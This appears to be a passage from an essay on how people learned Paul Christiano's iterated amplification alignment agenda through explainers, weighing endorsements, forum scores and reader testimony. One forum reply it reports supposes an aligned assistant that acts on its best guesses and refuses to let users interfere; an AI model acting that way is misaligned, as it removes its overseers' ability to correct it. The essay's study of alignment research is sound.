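Christiano's comments stop just before Nguyen's explanation of AlphaGo Zero, so he didn't review her account of HCH, her stories about Rosa and Kim, her sections on oversight and adversarial training, or her list of ways the agenda could fail. If he had continued at the same rate, he would have made another 18 to 36 comments on the rest of the overview. This estimate is rough because much of the second half reports critics' views, where he might have had less to correct, or a good deal more.

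Nguyen also didn't carry Christiano's corrections over into the part he hadn't read. He had told her that the agenda is meant to prevent only intentional catastrophic actions, not catastrophic mistakes, but one of her later headings is still about making sure that the AI "doesn't make catastrophic mistakes during amplification". He had also found her use of "self-improving" confusing, but she later uses it again to describe the AI that developers will probably need to build. A reader who skips to the later sections will find the same ideas without the warnings.

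Nguyen was careful, though not entirely consistent, about what Christiano's review meant. She wrote at the top of the overview that it didn't imply he endorsed any part of the text, especially the second half. In a comment below, she worried that people would take the second half at face value, and realised on checking the post that she hadn't made the limits of his review very clear. But when somebody asked for Christiano's current views on corrigibility, she suggested that the reader could perhaps assume he endorsed whatever he hadn't commented on in the part he read.

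It would be risky to treat Christiano's silence as endorsement. In the passage on short-term preferences, Nguyen writes that the user always knows better than the AI. This is hard to reconcile with an AI that serves what people would want after long reflection. Christiano commented on the paragraphs before and after Nguyen's claim, but not on the claim itself. He may have agreed with it, missed it, or decided it wasn't worth a comment, as unpaid reviewers usually do with some points.

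### Does an endorsement show that an explainer is accurate?

Even a text that Christiano approved may contain sentences that misstate his view. He may not have read a sentence, may have disagreed with it, or may have changed his mind since. All three happened with the texts he had a hand in.

Christiano didn't read the second half of Nguyen's overview, so his name at the top is no evidence that her explanation of security amplification is correct. He read and disagreed with her description of the agenda as a safe version of self-play. He had also read the drafts of Zhu's FAQ that contained serious errors. The fact that he read a text is therefore little evidence of its accuracy unless we also know what he thought of it.

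By 2020 Christiano no longer accepted that corrigibility implies intent alignment, which Nguyen had reported as his view from April 2018. The same claim follows fairly directly from Zhu's FAQ, which Christiano had endorsed two years earlier, because it includes alignment in its definition of corrigibility. It is unclear whether he had changed his mind or whether Zhu's description was always one of the many small points he would have put differently. Either way, a reader who relied on the endorsement would have been wrong about his view on this point by 2020.

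When Nguyen answered the question about Christiano's current views, she said she would have been surprised to have a good answer even a year earlier. She had often learned more about whether his thinking had changed from his remarks in discussions of other subjects than from his posts about corrigibility. Searching through old discussions is a lot to ask of newcomers, who read explainers largely to avoid it.

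Even when all three conditions hold, the text may mislead people. Christiano already knew what he meant by HCH, so he could fill in whatever was missing from Zhu's warning not to picture humans in the boxes. Newcomers had only the words, and at least one reader understood HCH less well after reading the warning. Zhu also admits in the FAQ that he is still partly confused about HCH. Christiano could accept the FAQ as an honest account of the agenda, but that would not clear up the confusion for other readers.

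Christiano's endorsement makes it unlikely that Zhu got a major part of the agenda wrong as Christiano saw it in July 2018. Nguyen's second half has no comparable endorsement. The endorsement is much weaker evidence about any particular phrase, or about what Christiano thought several years later.

### Errors beside their corrections

Shah found Nguyen's errors, with Christiano's corrections beside them, more useful than a text without the errors would have been. The forum's editors featured Nguyen's overview partly for this reason. The editor who announced it said that the contrast made it easier to find the right interpretation than either version would have alone.

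They are probably right about readers like themselves. Someone who already thinks of the agenda as self-play may miss the difference if a clean text just describes it as a safe version of deep learning. Christiano's objection makes the reader notice that difference. Zhu fixed his serious errors before publishing, so any reader who shared them would have to recognise the problem unaided.

Christiano wrote the printed corrections as brief notes to an author, so readers may find them hard to understand. In one, he says that expert iteration used to optimise a reward function "won't be limited in this way, but it will be safe". He almost certainly meant that it won't be safe, since the danger of optimising a simple reward was one of his main reasons for wanting a different method. Nguyen printed the comment unchanged, so a newcomer who trusted the correction over the text could come away believing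 the opposite of what Christiano thought.

In his comment on corrigibility, Christiano rejected the claim that it implies intent alignment but gave no example of an AI that is corrigible and not aligned, and a reader asked what one would look like. Somebody answered with an example of the reverse, an assistant that is aligned but not corrigible. You might want it to act on its best guesses and *not* let you interfere, perhaps so that other people can predict what it will do. Another person offered a character in a novel who splits off part of his own personality to pursue victory. The new part misunderstands his goals but lets him delete it when he decides to. The reader replied that this part still seemed to be trying to do what the character wanted, which is all that Christiano's definition of alignment requires.

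## Why many readers relied on the explainers

Christiano's essays were free to read, and the explainers linked to many of them. People still had reasons to start with an explainer, or to stop there. The essays were difficult, it was hard to tell which were current, and both the forum and the explainers kept pointing newcomers to other explainers. There is reasonable evidence for each of these causes, but much weaker evidence that many people learned the agenda *only* from explainers.

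### Hard essays and a hard idea

In a 2018 forum discussion about whether an AI could safely learn to be corrigible, a commenter told Christiano that his writings on alignment tended to be "the hardest to understand and easiest to misunderstand" of those by people they had debated at length online. This is only one person's judgment, but newcomers probably didn't find the writings any easier, and most of them couldn't ask Christiano what he meant, as the commenter could.

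The post that started the discussion illustrates the problem. Its author had read Christiano's essay on corrigibility, which lists things a corrigible AI should help people do, such as clarifying their preferences. He or she concluded that such an AI would need a nearly human ability to understand its user, and argued that it couldn't learn this safely. One of the forum's editors featured the post. Christiano then explained that he had meant only an AI that helps to the best of its abilities, however limited those are. The post's author added a warning at the top.

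Christiano thought the post was a reasonable response to what he had published, and said that his own essay had been unclear. His thinking had become much sharper since then, but the situation was still "pretty muddy", and he had no simple definition. He was also unsure how much to say publicly about early-stage ideas. Many of the essays were working notes on such ideas, so readers had to learn the ideas and also keep track of whether Christiano had since revised them or changed what he meant by words like "alignment".

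Nguyen concludes in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that nothing a newcomer could read or watch in 2019 was both easy to understand and complete.

| Resource | Nguyen's verdict |
|---|---|
| Christiano's forum sequence | Can be quite difficult to understand |
| Cotra's summary and Miles's video | Easy, but limited in scope and short on detail |
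| Zhu's FAQ | Clarifies important points without setting them in the context of the whole agenda |
| 80,000 Hours interview | Explains some intuitions, but isn't comprehensive and is in speech form |

Nguyen had a reason to find a gap, since she had written her overview to fill it. Her verdicts are still plausible, and they explain why somebody might start with Cotra, but they don't show that people avoided the essays. Nguyen quotes the essays herself, and when a reader asked her for material on corrigibility, she found a list of six texts from early in her research, two of them by Christiano.

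Length was probably a minor obstacle. LessWrong lists 17 posts by Christiano under iterated amplification, and its estimated reading times add up to just under two hours, which is slightly too low because one post only links to a technical paper. Cotra's summary, Zhu's FAQ and Nguyen's overview together take a little over an hour. Someone who wanted to understand a research agenda could easily find the extra hour, so the bigger obstacle seems to have been how hard each page was to understand.

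Some of that difficulty comes from the idea itself. Neel Nanda, in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, calls iterated amplification "a notoriously hard idea to explain well" and gives it more words than most of the other approaches he covers. Nanda drafted the introduction while he was an intern at DeepMind. He had spent a few months trying to get into alignment work and had found the whole field confusing, which he says is common.

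The questions people asked on the forum also suggest that the idea is hard. LessWrong's list includes five questions from 2019 to 2021 whose titles ask how the scheme works or how it differs from others. One asks how iterated amplification can exceed human abilities, and another whether it is really more powerful than imitation. Dai, who knew the agenda as well as almost anyone outside it, asked what was wrong with some analogies he was using to understand it. All five questions came after Cotra's summary and Zhu's FAQ. The explainers may have helped, but the subject was still hard, and readers might have struggled even with better-written essays.

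### Where newcomers were sent

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu sends beginners first to Cotra's explainer, then to discussions of the agenda by Yudkowsky, Dai and the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, and only then gives the address of Christiano's blog. A beginner who followed this order would read one explainer and several critics and commentators before any of Christiano's essays.

More than half of the answers in Zhu's FAQ end with links to further reading, and these links lead to about 20 of Christiano's essays. Readers could therefore use the FAQ as an index to the blog or as a substitute for it.

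People kept linking to the FAQ for years. The links listed beneath it include a 2020 directory of open research questions on the Effective Altruism Forum and a November 2024 fundraising appeal for LessWrong.

LessWrong's page on the subject steered newcomers more strongly. In 2025 it opened with the one-sentence definition that leaves out the overseeing team. Cotra's summary came first in the list of posts, followed by a critique by Yudkowsky, Zhu's FAQ and Harth's guide. The first essay by Christiano was sixth, and the preface to his sequence was ninth. Someone who read the whole list in order would spend about an hour and a half on other people's writing before reaching his.

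People who wrote explainers used them too. A commenter told Nguyen that they had read about AlphaGo Zero on Wikipedia without entirely understanding it, but had understood her description immediately. Nguyen replied that a video by Miles had been extremely helpful to her. She had presented distillation as the step that saves computation. Another commenter, drawing on a conversation with Shah, thought that amplification saves some too, because a model learns faster from an amplified team's answers than from an unaided person's. This commenter had found the point one of the most confusing things about the scheme and still wasn't sure they had it right.

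Nanda's draft explains the scheme with a personal assistant who gets help from copies of a model, and it distils by imitation, as Cotra does in her worked example. It also describes each round as two steps forward and one step back, as Zhu does. Nanda probably took these details from Cotra and Zhu, or from people who had read them.

Nanda includes the stronger overseer that shorter accounts leave out. But he also writes that the amplified system should remain aligned, because it only involves copying an aligned model and giving the copies to a human. Christiano considered this step one of his main unsolved problems. Nanda labelled the draft partly published, otherwise abandoned and "extremely out of date", so it is better evidence of how people were explaining the idea than of what they ended up believing.

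### What forum votes can show

Explainers did better than essays in LessWrong's votes. The table gives the figures from 2025. Christiano's essay *Capability amplification* sets out the problem of making a more capable system from a weaker one.

| Text | Written by | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paul's research agenda FAQ* | Zhu | 128 | 74 |
| Overview of the agenda | Nguyen | 120 | 20 |
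| *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* | Cotra | 47 | 14 |
| *Capability amplification* | Christiano | 24 | 8 |

*Capability amplification* is a reasonable example. The 17 posts by Christiano on the list have a median score of 29 points. The highest score is 60, for a post that offers a prize for finding problems with his approach and has 63 comments.

Forum scores are an unreliable measure of readership, so the FAQ may not have had five times as many readers as the essay. Cotra's summary is the clearest example. Zhu, Nguyen and Christiano all directed people to it, yet it has far fewer points than the FAQ, probably because it had been on Christiano's blog for more than eight months before it appeared on the forum, and people who had already read it there had little reason to vote for it. The same is true of many of his essays.

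LessWrong's points don't measure how many people voted for a post, since votes from established users are worth more. The editors also featured both the FAQ and Nguyen's overview, which brought them to people who weren't looking for them. Someone who enjoyed Christiano's whole sequence would have to vote more than 20 times to show it, while someone who liked the FAQ had to vote only once.

Comments are no better as a measure of readership. Many of the FAQ's 74 comments belong to the long argument that began when Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano endorsed it. The argument shows that the FAQ was a useful place for experts to disagree, but beginners seldom comment, so the total is little evidence of how many of them read it.

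The scores are also mostly old. A list of links under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, from some time after November 2025, shows the FAQ with 131 points, only three more than before. Either very few new people were reading it by then or new readers weren't voting. We can't tell which from the scores, so they are almost useless for judging how people learned about the agenda in recent years.

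LessWrong also holds an annual review in which users vote on the best posts of an earlier year. According to *2018 review voting results* (2020), the FAQ came seventh among the 20 posts about AI in the vote. None of Christiano's amplification essays reached the top ten, but *Arguments about fast takeoff*, his post on how suddenly powerful AI might arrive, came third. Voters therefore rewarded Christiano's own writing on another subject, which fits the view that amplification was especially hard to present. But the comparison is flawed because the forum dates several of the central essays, including *Capability amplification*, to 2019, so they couldn't have competed in a vote on posts from 2018.

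### What readers said about the FAQ

One reader commented that the FAQ was the first text that made them feel they understood the agenda "in its entirety" rather than in bits and pieces. They thought it was a major factor in their eventually coming to work on the agenda. This is the strongest evidence that an explainer mattered, because the reader is describing a change in their own career and, by working on the agenda, had a good chance of finding out whether the FAQ had misled them.

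For this reader, though, the FAQ seems to have connected ideas they had already picked up somewhere. The essays are an obvious possible source, so this case isn't evidence that the FAQ replaced them.

*10 posts I like in the 2018 review* (2020) similarly picks the FAQ and Yudkowsky's critique as a pair, and says that together they were "maybe the first time" the writer had really understood Christiano's ideas. This also suggests earlier attempts. The critique may have helped, even though Yudkowsky had warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal, because a critic has to say which assumptions a plan depends on, and a newcomer may find those harder to pick out of a friendly account. The FAQ could then show which of those assumptions Christiano actually made.

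Such comments come from a small and unusual group. The annual review invites people to say which posts helped them, so it collects praise. A reader who misunderstood the FAQ might well have felt they understood it and praised it too. Someone who learned everything from the essays had no particular reason to say so.

At least one reader read Christiano's own writing. *Me taking some notes on Paul’s sequence on his approach to alignment* is an undated page of notes on his forum sequence. The writer follows the argument closely, asks whether there are many tasks that people can't split up, and worries that the system might become unable to break down its work any further and stop improving.

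The notes also describe distillation as "imitative learning". They record a remark by someone called N, who sees the scheme as a way to get powerful AI *without* reinforcement learning, which N finds scary. So the writer had gone to the official sequence and still believed that distillation means copying.

The notes divide the scheme into two functions, "distill" and "amplify", and require each to preserve alignment, just as Cotra's summary does. This is probably because the official sequence includes that summary. The writer had read Christiano's sequence, probably absorbed an explainer as part of it, and got a further interpretation from N. Even with one person's written notes, it is hard to tell whether they learned the agenda from the essays or from somebody else.

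### A description at third hand

Some people learned about the idea from sources even further removed from Christiano. Someone writing a review of a collection of LessWrong essays asked in a comment thread, "How would you describe the core ideas of IDA?" and promised to include the answer to make the review more accurate. A commenter replied with the description that starts from an aligned system M and amplifies it into Amp(M). The reviewer later reported adding it to the review and crediting the commenter.

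Readers who learned about the agenda from that review got Christiano's idea from a reviewer who had got it from a commenter. The description was accurate about the loop but less careful about why it should be safe. The commenter wrote that amplification should preserve alignment because letting an aligned agent think for longer shouldn't make it stop being aligned. The commenter added that this depended on the details, but that intuitively it "shouldn't be too hard".

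This treats the same unsolved problem as lightly as Nanda's draft does. The commenter hedged, writing that the amplified system could "hopefully" oversee the next model, but a reviewer can easily drop a hedge when fitting an answer into a paragraph about something else. The reviewer also planned to explain why nobody could try the scheme yet. That was fair if the reviewer meant the full scheme, but OpenAI had tried a toy version in 2018.

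The exchange shows that asking a stranger could seem easier than finding the answer in the essays, even to someone who wanted to be accurate and was about to publish. It is a single case, so it can't show how often people learned about the agenda this way.

### Courses, and what nobody counted

A course can introduce people to a text they would never have searched a forum for. *AIS 101: Task decomposition for scalable oversight*, which Charbel-Raphaël Segerie posted in July 2023, is titled like a lesson and links to Nguyen's overview. If students followed the link, they saw her mistakes alongside Christiano's corrections. But a link in a 19-minute read may only be a suggestion. Even a compulsory reading list would show what teachers chose, which can differ a good deal from what students read.

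Votes, comments, links and testimonials don't measure how many people read an explainer and never went on to the essays. Newsletter figures don't either, since a subscriber who opened an issue might already have known Christiano's blog well. Measuring this would require a survey asking a broad group of people in the field what they read first, whether they later read Christiano himself, and what they think happens in the distillation step. The last question would help because people can forget where they learned something, and a wrong answer might be a sign that they once read an explainer they no longer remember.
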